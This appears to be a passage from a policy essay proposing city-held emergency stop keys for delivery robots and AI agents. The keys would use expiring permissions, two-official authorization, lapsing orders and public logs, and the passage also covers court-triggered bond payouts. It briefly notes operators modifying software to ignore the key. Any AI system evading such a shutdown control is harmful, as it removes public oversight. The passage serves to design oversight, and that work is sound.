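A city could also hold a digital key for stopping robots. *ERC-8220* includes an optional "emergency circuit breaker" for AI agents. In a version for delivery robots, each robot might need a digital permission that expires after ten minutes unless the network renews it. If a city official used the key to withdraw the permission, the robot would clear any crossing it was on and then park. A robot that lost its connection would do the same when its permission expired, so an operator couldn't evade the order by keeping its robots offline.

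The city would need to limit the key's use. One official might be able to stop a single robot, but stopping a fleet would take two, so a thief with one stolen key couldn't halt every delivery in the city. A stop order could lapse after three days unless a hearing confirmed it. A public record of the time and reason for each stop would help operators challenge misuse. Because a blockchain takes time to confirm an entry, the city should send urgent orders directly to the operator and the robot, then record them on the blockchain afterwards. Police would still have to remove robots whose operators had altered the software to ignore the key.

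A public authority could also decide when the bond is paid out. A city could require a contract that releases the money when a court signs an order, which would solve the problem of assets that nobody can seize. The woman could then receive her share on the day she won her case, and compulsory insurance could cover the rest. An ordinary surety bond, which California already accepts from robotaxi companies, serves much the same purpose. The blockchain version might pay sooner, and anyone could check that the money was still there.
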